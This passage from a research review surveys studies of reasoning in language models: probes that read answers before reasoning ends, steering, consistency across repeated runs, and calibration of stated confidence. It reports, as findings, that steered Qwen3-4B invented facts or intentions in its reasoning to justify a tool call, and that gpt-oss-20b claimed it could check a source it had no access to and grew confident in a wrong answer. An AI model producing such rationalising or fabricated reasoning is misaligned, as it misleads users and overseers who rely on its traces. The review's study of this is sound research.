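They also trained probes to detect the boundary and stop the trace there, which shortened traces by up to 55%. They describe the effect on performance as negligible, but it varied. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the original accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved only 6% of tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

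In other experiments, the answer settled later. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that in nearly all the models tested, the average probability of the final answer kept rising as the model was given more of the trace. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed the decisions of a model that can choose not to act. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, the probe did no better than a text-only baseline, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC had reached 0.976.

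### Choices that show up before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has already decided, before it starts reasoning, to call an external tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. They trained probes on the activations just before the first reasoning token, using Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks. The probes predicted the eventual choice with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The predictions got worse early in the trace but were almost perfect by its end.

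The probes could score this well without the model having decided anything. The prompt lists the available tools, and if none of them fits the request, an outside reader could also guess that the model won't call one. So the researchers tried to change the choice directly. They took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other replies, and called the difference v. They then replaced the model's activations h at one layer with

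$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where a positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative α pushes it away. This technique is called steering.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The 79% came from steering GLM-Z1-9B towards tools on BFCL. The strongest steering away from tools on When2Call flipped only 11% of that model's decisions. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped none, so the effect did not come from disturbing the model in general.

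When steering changed the model's choice, the reasoning often supported the new one. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the changes in reasoning. Their classifications agreed for 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these, both classified the reasoning as inventing facts or intentions to justify the call.

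This is good evidence that a trace can rationalise a choice that something else caused, but weaker evidence that the choice was complete before the reasoning began. Although the researchers computed v from activations before the trace, they kept adding it while the model wrote. Qwen3-4B was also easier to flip when it reasoned than when it didn't (62% against 29%, for pushes towards tools on When2Call), as one would expect if the push accumulates over a longer text.

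Calling a tool is also a simpler choice than answering a question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes work by Cox and colleagues that extends the finding to answers. Their probes predicted the final answer before the reasoning began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and steering flipped more than half of the answers.

Jo's own experiment shows how such readings can mislead. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen's activations just before it gave its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including 5 of the 6 in which Qwen went on to recommend driving. The sample is tiny, and the readings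 depended heavily on how Jo worded the question. But if the result holds up, a probe in those five runs could have read an answer that Qwen then didn't give.

### Can an answer be readable before the model prefers it?

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) argues that being able to decode an answer early in the reasoning does not show that the model has committed to it. The evidence comes from addition problems given to three checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of training.

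On 100 sums with two- or four-digit numbers, the final version of the model got 98% right without any reasoning and 95% right with its complete reasoning trace. When Dalton cut the traces off two-thirds of the way through and forced an answer, the model got 17% right. Dalton suggests that a half-finished sum pulls the model towards partial results, such as the digit it has just worked out.

Dalton also counted a trace as settled once the forced answer was right and stayed right at every later check. On four- and six-digit sums, at most 18.8% of traces had settled halfway through and at most 44.4% had settled 80% of the way through, regardless of which version wrote the trace and which read it. The count excludes traces that settled on a wrong answer, so the true share of settled traces could be somewhat higher.

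The probing results support the argument only in part. Before any reasoning, probes predicted whether a column of the sum would receive a carried 1 with 71–74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Steering along the probe's direction did not change the answers, so the activations contained information that this method could not use to control the output. The probes could not decode the digits of the answer, so Dalton did not observe a final answer that was decodable before the model preferred it.

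The two studies covered different problems, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with a commitment boundary near the middle of the trace. Scalena and colleagues excluded any problem the model could solve without reasoning, which would exclude most of Dalton's shorter sums. On those sums, the model could already give the answer before writing out its working, but it moves away from that answer partway through and later returns to it. An answer forced in the middle therefore reflects the effect of the unfinished text as well as the model's progress.

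### Do models change their minds for the better?

Reasoning traces often contain phrases like "Wait, let me reconsider", which suggest that the model hasn't settled on an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million traces for real changes of approach. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, and also trained the smallest on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour sliding-block puzzles. They then used GPT-4o to label the traces in which a model switched strategies.

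Only 6.31% of traces contained such a shift. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most shifts came from sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. After adjusting for which problem the model was working on, the gap shrank to about 8 percentage points. On crosswords there was no clear effect. GPT-4o was also less accurate on mathematics when it changed approach.

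A spontaneous reversal is therefore mostly a sign that the model is having difficulty. Boppana and colleagues found that reversals occurred almost only in responses where their probes showed a large shift in the predicted answer. Both findings would make sense if models change course when they are unsure and are also more often wrong in those cases. The wording alone doesn't reliably show whether the answer is changing, though. Scalena and colleagues found that sentences after the commitment boundary often began with hedges and rechecks, although the answer no longer changed.

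Prompting a model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the mathematics problems again with an added line telling the model that it needed to reconsider, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About twice as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

### What the rest of the trace adds

Resampling gives the most direct view of whether later text still matters. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) includes one trace in full, in which OLMo-3.1-32B-Think finds the area of a seven-sided figure for an AIME 2025 problem. The researchers cut it at 128 line breaks and had the model finish it 16 times from each. These are some of the points where they compared the results before and after a step:

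| Share of trace written | Correct endings before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| 25% | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 31% | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| 63% | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| 65% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| 76% | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

About a quarter of the way through its reasoning, the model correctly calculated the area as 588. It then wrote that this must be wrong, because the triangle in the problem has the same area and the figure was supposed to fit inside it. Some continuations abandoned the correct answer even though the model had already written it.

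Some of the early swings could be noise, since 16 completions would usually include 11 to 16 correct ones even if the chance of a correct ending had stayed at 0.85. Noise can't explain the last quarter of the trace, where the researchers report that every completion was correct at every point they checked. The outcome was still uncertain well past halfway, but it settled with nearly a quarter of the text left to write.

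When an answer settles early, the remaining text looks like deliberation but hardly changes the answer distribution. Suppose that by the midpoint 6 traces in 10 have settled on A and the other 4 on B. Stopping them all there would give the same 60/40 split as letting them finish. The finished traces would look more convincing because they would also contain checks and arguments for the answer already reached. Those checks are weak evidence that the answer is correct, since traces that settled on A and traces that settled on B would contain similar ones. A fresh run is more informative because it starts before the split and could reach the other answer.

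## Does reasoning narrow or widen the spread of answers over repeated runs?

Experiments have found that reasoning can either narrow or widen the spread of a model's answers over repeated runs. The direction depends partly on how the model answers without reasoning. If its direct answers are scattered guesses, working through the problem can lead more runs to the same answer. If it tends to give the same direct answer, reasoning can widen the spread, because each run can produce a different trace and reach a different answer.

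### Grouping answers by meaning

Researchers have to group responses that mean the same thing before they can measure agreement. For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to reduce each response to a short answer and then determine which answers were equivalent, so "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" ended up in the same group.

The share of runs in the largest group then serves as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 responses mean Paris, the model answers "Paris" with a confidence of 0.7. Write B(x, z) for the group that response z to question x belongs to. The confidence is

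$$c(x) = \max_k \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x).$$

Calibration here means that the largest group's share matches how often that group is right.

Researchers call the entropy over these groups semantic entropy. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Mapping from Meaning* that this grouping ignores partial similarity, because two answers are either in the same group or not. They instead represent each answer's meaning as a vector and measure how widely the vectors spread. This suits long answers, but two sentences that differ only in one crucial number can have very similar vectors.

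### Why direct answers should be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when this kind of confidence will match accuracy. It applies to pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, without further training to follow instructions or earn rewards.

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next. Suppose that whenever a model has 70% confidence in its top answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. With two possible answers, its average penalty on those questions is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, in general, a model is perfectly calibrated over groups of answers exactly when raising or lowering the probability of the whole top group, according to that group's current probability, would not reduce the penalty.

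The theory then assumes that pretraining makes every easy improvement, so a model that could easily learn to correct its overconfidence would have learned to during pretraining.

How easy the correction is depends on the fact that the model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, which might be "It's" or "The". That requires estimating how likely each opening is to end in Paris. So the model must be able to predict its own answer distribution before it starts writing, although it doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with such estimates at every point in its response would need only a small extra computation to make the correction, but they don't prove that training finds this computation.

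A model can plausibly make this prediction for "What is the capital of France?", but usually can't for a long calculation. Reasoning therefore removes the theory's grounds for expecting calibration. The theory does not predict whether the model will become overconfident or underconfident.

### What the evaluations found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of their four datasets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, contain factual questions. The others are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly competition-level mathematics. They used up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and sampled 50 responses per question. They ran all four datasets without reasoning, and the two mathematics datasets with reasoning as well.

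Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the tests. Answering in a word rather than a sentence made little difference, and neither did model size.

To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five pretrained Qwen2.5 models to predict the model's answer distribution on GSM8K from the question alone. Calibration was worse where the add-on predicted poorly, which happened mainly when the model reasoned. This supports the theory, but the test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, from one model family and one dataset.

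On GSM8K, pretrained models that reasoned were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but only a weak plurality of runs produced it. Answer-token probabilities after a single trace show the opposite error, overconfidence.

When they reasoned, instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. Many were also overconfident when they answered directly, so reasoning can't have caused all of their miscalibration.

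Reasoning can leave a model underconfident even when it narrows the distribution of answers. Suppose a model's most common answer appears in 20% of runs and is right 20% of the time without reasoning, but appears in 70% of runs and is nearly always right with reasoning. The runs now agree far more, but calibration is much worse because accuracy rose more than agreement.

### How small errors scatter the answers

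A weak plurality can arise from a small chance of error at each step. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the model has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each, and any mistake spoils the answer. The model then reaches the right answer in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰). The other runs go wrong in different places and ways, so their answers scatter.

Suppose a model gives the right answer in 67% of runs and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 20 values, so that each has a share of less than 2%. The right answer would win a vote among 50 runs more than 99% of the time. A researcher who took the 67% share as the model's confidence and compared it with the vote's accuracy would find the model underconfident by about 33 percentage points.

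The spread is very sensitive to the error rate:

| Chance of error at each step | Runs that reach the right answer | Pairs of runs that agree | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 0.2 bits |
| 0.5% | 90% | 82% | 0.9 bits |
| 2% | 67% | 45% | 2.4 bits |
| 5% | 36% | 15% | 3.7 bits |

Whether 2.4 bits counts as widening depends on the spread of the direct answers. A model that can't do the sum without reasoning might guess evenly among 50 plausible figures, which is 5.6 bits, and reasoning would narrow that distribution. Another model might give the same wrong figure 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly over 20 values, which is 0.9 bits. Reasoning would widen that distribution and improve the model's answers.

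Real mistakes are not independent in this way. If every faulty run misread the problem the same way, the 33% of wrong answers would all match and the entropy would be only 0.9 bits. With a 5% error rate, that shared mistake would win the vote with 64% of the answers, and the model would be confidently wrong. This could be why instruction-tuned models were overconfident on the harder mathematics problems, though the evaluations didn't test it.

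Runs can also diverge before any mistake occurs. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes experiments in which changing one of a trace's opening tokens, for example from "Okay" to "To", caused large changes in the trace's length and in accuracy on mathematics problems. Some openings led to a direct sequence of steps and others to repeated checking and backtracking, even though the changed words had no bearing on the problem.

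### When reasoning should narrow the distribution

Reasoning is most likely to narrow the spread when a problem has one answer that the model can't produce immediately but can work out reliably. Different traces can then take different routes to the same answer. Checking for mistakes also helps narrow the spread. If the model in the 20-step example caught and fixed half of its mistakes, the share of right answers would rise from 67% to 82%.

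Reasoning is more likely to widen the spread of answers when direct answers already agree and the trace introduces choices that the model makes differently each time. For example, a yes-or-no question about a blurry image may have no calculation that settles it, and different traces may discuss different features of the image.

### Turning reasoning on and off

Few studies have compared how often a model's answers agree across repeated runs with and without reasoning. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, using 1,192 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. They asked each question three times at a temperature of 0.8 and counted how often all three answers were identical. With reasoning on, this consistency fell by 8.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.84% for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL. Reasoning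 improved accuracy on the scan questions only slightly.

*The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), a study of AI agents, measured how often two runs of the same task agreed. For several open-weight models, agreement was 90–99% without reasoning and 65–94% with it. Agreement for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose slightly with reasoning, from 77% to 81%, whereas it fell on the medical scans.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested models on 100 brainteasers, such as whether to search online for help or phone the provider when the internet is down. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its total of 300 responses per model implies three. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 77.3% to 80.3% and the share of questions it got right every time from 71% to 74%, so the gap between the two figures did not change. The gap widened for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose accuracy rose from 70.7%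 to 74.0% while the share it always got right rose only from 63% to 64%.

The totals also show that Claude gave 19 correct answers to questions it sometimes got wrong, both with and without reasoning. GPT-5.4 gave 23 such answers without reasoning and 30 with it. On these puzzles, reasoning improved accuracy a little without making the models more dependable, although 100 questions are too few to put much weight on a difference of seven answers.

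Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the length of reasoning. They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their experiments and split each model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is error that persists when the answers are averaged over runs, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong option. Variance is error from answers that differ between runs. The researchers calculated what proportion of the total error was variance. This proportion can rise even as answers become more stable. For example, if total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, the proportion doubles from 25% to 50%.

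Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that took longer to reason about, which is expected because those questions were harder. Comparing runs of the same question removes this difference in difficulty. The researchers split the runs for each GPQA science question at the median trace length, and variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer runs. Accuracy was similar in both halves, so the longer runs probably agreed with each other less. However, some of the variation came from the prompts, because each run included a different random set of example questions.

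Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the proportion of error due to variance for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget leaves more room to backtrack and correct mistakes. This result is compatible with the higher proportion found in unusually long traces, since an unusually long trace may be a sign that a run has got into difficulty.

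### How stable are current models?

Newer models still give different results on repeated runs. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation. Using one agent program, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a task at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

A more capable model can be much more consistent across runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared two OpenAI models, Luna and the stronger Sol, which diagnosed the causes of the same system failures three times each. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2–7 percentage points higher for Sol, but Luna solved 32–36% of cases in some passes and not others, compared with 7–8% for Sol. Both models used medium reasoning effort, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

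Some studies find very little variation, partly because of what they measure. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), responses to questions about bird flu had average similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1 under all five reasoning prompts tested. The scores compare the overall meaning of responses, so two responses that disagree on an important fact could still score highly. The figures also include no direct answers for comparison.

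Overall test scores can hide even more changes in individual answers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that models' total scores had a standard deviation of less than 0.6 percentage points between runs. But a total stays the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The paper also notes that a model can be consistently wrong on particular questions.

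Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies in which outputs varied between identical requests even with greedy decoding.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, comes from Google. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but they were consistently right, across repeated tries and all four questions, on an average of 85.8% of families.

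Part of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Each family of questions was also built from one that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once in four tries, so the result doesn't estimate how often leading models get easy questions wrong in general. It does show that a 3% error rate can be spread across many questions, leaving a user unable to rely on a model even for a type of task it almost always gets right.

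Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. More reasoning can't easily correct an image the model has misread.

### Repeated runs and reworded questions

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the questions in a family differ in their wording, objects or layout. The exam's consistency score combines two kinds of variation, because a model can fail a family either when its answers to the same question vary or when it reliably gets one version right and another wrong.

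Cox and colleagues separate sampling uncertainty, which appears when the same prompt is run again, from paraphrase uncertainty, which appears when someone asks the same question in different words. With W for the wording and R for the trace, the total entropy of the answers is

$$H(A) = H(A \mid R, W) + I(A;R \mid W) + I(A;W).$$

For a fixed wording, the first two terms are the familiar split between the uncertainty left after a trace and the differences between traces. The last term, I(A;W), measures how much the answer depends on the wording, which repeating a single prompt cannot reveal.

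Suppose a model answers A 90% of the time under one wording and 10% of the time under another. Someone who repeated either prompt would measure 0.47 bits of entropy and conclude that the model's answers were fairly consistent. Pooling the answers from both wordings gives an even split, which has 1 bit of entropy, and 0.53 bits of that comes from the wording. Cox and colleagues found that sampling across several paraphrases gave uncertainty scores that better separated right answers from wrong ones, without lowering accuracy.

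*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) measured the effect of wording on a simple task. Models read a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and answered a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. In the reworded version, some statements took the form "Bob is behind Amy".

Shuffling the list again changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Rewording all the statements as well lowered agreement among GPT-4.1's answers by 12.4 points and among GPT-5's by 9.7 points. Answers can vary from run to run in both comparisons, so the additional disagreement should come from the wording. Neither model was reasoning much, because GPT-4.1 answered directly and GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting.

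The same experiment shows that a model's total score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original questions and 72% on the reworded ones, but out of about 1,800 pairs, 278 answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right.

Jiang and Zhai then varied how much GPT-5.4 reasoned:

| Reasoning effort | Agreement between wordings, 4 to 1,024 people | Agreement, 2,048 people | Accuracy, 2,048 people: original | Reworded |
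|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 96.0% | 82.5% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 68.5% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.4% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

For lines of up to 1,024 people, this is the clearest case of reasoning narrowing the spread of answers. The model sampled each answer separately, so answers to different wordings could agree 99.4% of the time only if repeated runs on a single wording also agreed almost every time. The task has one right answer and simple steps that lead to it, which fits the conditions for narrowing. But the figures don't show how much of the disagreement without reasoning came from the wording and how much from sampling.

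With 2,048 people, high effort made the model much more accurate on the original wording but slightly less accurate on the reworded one, so the two sets of answers often disagreed. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented these problems, so length may not be the only cause. Agreement was highest at low effort, where accuracy was poor. After correcting for the agreement that a general preference for "yes" or "no" would produce, they found almost no agreement left. Judging from their figures, the model gave the same answer about 90% of the time, whatever the question, so its answers to the two wordings agreed mostly because of this preference.

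## Do models state their confidence more accurately after reasoning, and does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models usually state their confidence more accurately than similar models without reasoning training. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve that accuracy, and on obscure factual questions it often makes the models more likely to give wrong answers. Stated confidence is often the only measure of a model's certainty that a user can get from a single run.

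### Comparing models with and without reasoning training

The strongest evidence of an improvement comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. They told every model to solve the question step by step, assess its confidence, and choose one of ten levels, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Because both kinds of model reasoned before answering, the study compares long, exploratory traces with short ones.

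The six sets of questions came from two trivia collections and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice exams. The reasoning model had a better expected calibration error (ECE), Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, all on multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was lower. The researchers attribute the lower AUROC to the answer options. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was on the list, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to choose the nearest option. This difference helped to rank their answers by how likely they were to be correct, although both figures were usually too high.

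The trivia results are the most informative because long reasoning hardly changed accuracy there. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 71.8% of questions right and had an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, got 72.7% right and had an ECE of 0.042. The ordinary model stated 85% or 95% confidence for more than four-fifths of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range of confidence levels. On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions, one reasoning model was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart despite getting fewer answers right.

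The count of 33 needs a small correction because the published scores for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical on every dataset, probably due to a copying error. Without these two models, reasoning still does better in 21 of 24 comparisons. But Qwen3 would have been the cleanest test, since the same weights can run with long reasoning on or off.

### How doubts in the trace affect the stated figure

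Yoon and colleagues credit the improvement to habits such as considering alternatives and backtracking. To test this, they removed one ingredient at a time from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and had the model answer again with the edited trace in view. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Trace the model could see | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
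| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing alternatives and backtracking left the model's accuracy unchanged but made its ECE slightly worse than with no reasoning. Removing only the hedges made the model overconfident, and it stated almost nothing but 95% or 65%. Its AUROC still rose, because the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers generally wrong. The hedges therefore seem to affect how high the stated confidence is more than how well it ranks the answers.

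R1-Distill may have based its stated confidence on how doubtful the text sounded, so these edits don't show that exploring alternatives made it better at estimating whether its answers are correct. The version without alternatives kept only the text that supported the final answer, so the model saw a one-sided argument. Tu and colleagues found that a weak judge accepts more wrong answers after reading an argument for them.

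Reasoning can improve stated confidence while making answer-token probabilities less useful, perhaps because the trace already contains the answer but doesn't contain the confidence figure in the same way. A model that narrowly prefers one of two candidates after reasoning can state 65% confidence in an answer to which it assigns a token probability of 0.99.

Two further tests also suggest that better calibration comes from the trace rather than from something special about the trained models. Yoon and colleagues stopped traces at intervals and asked for an answer. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as more of their own trace was included, while the ordinary models' calibration did not improve consistently. The researchers then gave ordinary models three examples of long, exploratory reasoning to imitate. This cut the ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA from 0.150 to 0.029, while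 accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%.

### When accuracy does most of the work

Other studies found large improvements in calibration that came mostly from better answers. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary models with models that had learned to imitate long reasoning traces, and with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

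ECE is never smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level, the two are equal, so adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence. On the AIME mathematics problems, this gives:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, after imitating traces | 65.7% | 0.240 | 90% |
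| Skywork-OR1-32B, after reinforcement learning as well | 51.3% | 0.183 | 70% |

Imitating traces cut the ECE by two-thirds. The model became much better at mathematics, while its average confidence stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning seems to have had a different effect, since Skywork was less accurate than R1-Distill but the gap in confidence was larger than the gap in accuracy. AUROC rose at each stage, from 0.70 to 0.81 to 0.93, so the models' confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

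The pattern reversed for the smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts that models often get wrong. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.702, worse than the 0.623 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Yoon and colleagues compared the same two models on TriviaQA and found that R1-Distill was much better calibrated.

The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of this conflict. R1-Distill answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but 7% of SimpleQA questions. Its average stated confidence must have been between 69% and 77% on TriviaQA, and the same calculation as above gives about 78% on SimpleQA. If a model's stated confidence stays near 75% on all questions, it will look well calibrated on a dataset where it gets three-quarters of them right and badly overconfident on one where it gets nearly all of them wrong. The two teams also used different prompts, which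 could account for some of the difference.

The reasoning models also rarely declined to answer. Across SimpleQA and a second factual test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined to answer 2,492 questions, compared with 76 for R1-Distill and 63 for Skywork. When the reasoning models answered questions that Qwen had declined, they were right less than 4% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues scored calibration only on attempted questions, which favours a model that declines the hard ones. But R1-Distill was still worse calibrated on the questions both models attempted, with an ECE of 0.640 against 0.591. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515, although it too declined fewer questions. Yoon and colleagues also found that reasoning models' advantage grew with model size.

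### How overconfident reasoning models remain

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four reasoning models from early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model. The models often stated confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. The study didn't include non-reasoning counterparts, so its first set of results shows how well calibrated these models were, but not whether reasoning had helped.

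Calibration was good on easy benchmarks and poor on hard ones. For three of the models, the correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) across five benchmarks was close to −1, which would be expected if their confidence stayed high regardless of difficulty. The correlation was −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated model overall.

Asking a model to criticize a finished reasoning trace sometimes made the stated confidence more accurate. When asked what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra, a model answered 1961 with 75% confidence (the correct year was 1969). Mei and colleagues then gave the trace to a fresh copy of the model and told it to look for flaws. The copy identified that the answer relied on a rough guess from the artists' biographies, and lowered the confidence to 20%.

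Instructing the models to find flaws improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider slightly worsened average calibration.

### Changing the reasoning budget

Two models can differ in much more than how long they reason, so a better test of extra reasoning is to vary the budget of a single model. Mei and colleagues did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high effort. For an overconfident model,

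$$\text{change in overconfidence} = \text{change in average confidence} - \text{change in accuracy}.$$

On GPQA, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy hardly improved and ECE rose. The extra reasoning seems to have made the models more confident on both tests, and to have improved calibration only on GPQA because accuracy rose more than confidence there.

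The abstract of the preprint *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, although calibration improved on average across its five benchmarks. The increase in overconfidence is clearer in a separate analysis of questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the expected calibration error equals the average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini between low and high effort, but by only 2 points for Claude.

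Extra reasoning can also turn "I don't know" into a wrong answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how much 14 models reasoned on three factual tests without access to search. They told most of the models to answer only when sure, so answering or declining served as a yes-or-no report of confidence.

Extra reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, and several made more errors. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its average trace grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rise was 9 points for GPT-5 and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower reasoning effort.

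The opposite happened in two models. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors on SimpleQA when it reasoned for longer, but 93% of the errors that disappeared became "I don't know" rather than the right answer. Whether errors rose or fell, the main change was in how willing the models were to answer, and they didn't seem to recall many more facts.

Zhao and colleagues give an example of a model becoming more confident in a guess as it reasons. Asked when a researcher had received an honour, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", wrote that it could check the researcher's CV, though it had no means of doing so, and ended up "fairly sure" of a wrong answer.

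They also report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% at high effort, and take this as a sign of confirmation bias. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17% of one is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a low-effort trace. Measured in tokens, the wrong answers probably appeared later at high effort. The repeated, invented support for an early guess is better evidence of bias than where the guess appears.

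More reasoning adds little on such questions because a model can only recall a fact that can't be inferred from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Reasoning can bring out what the model's weights contain but can't add information about the right answer. Zhao and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on accuracy. That limit doesn't apply to confidence, which can keep rising as the model writes more text in support of a guess.

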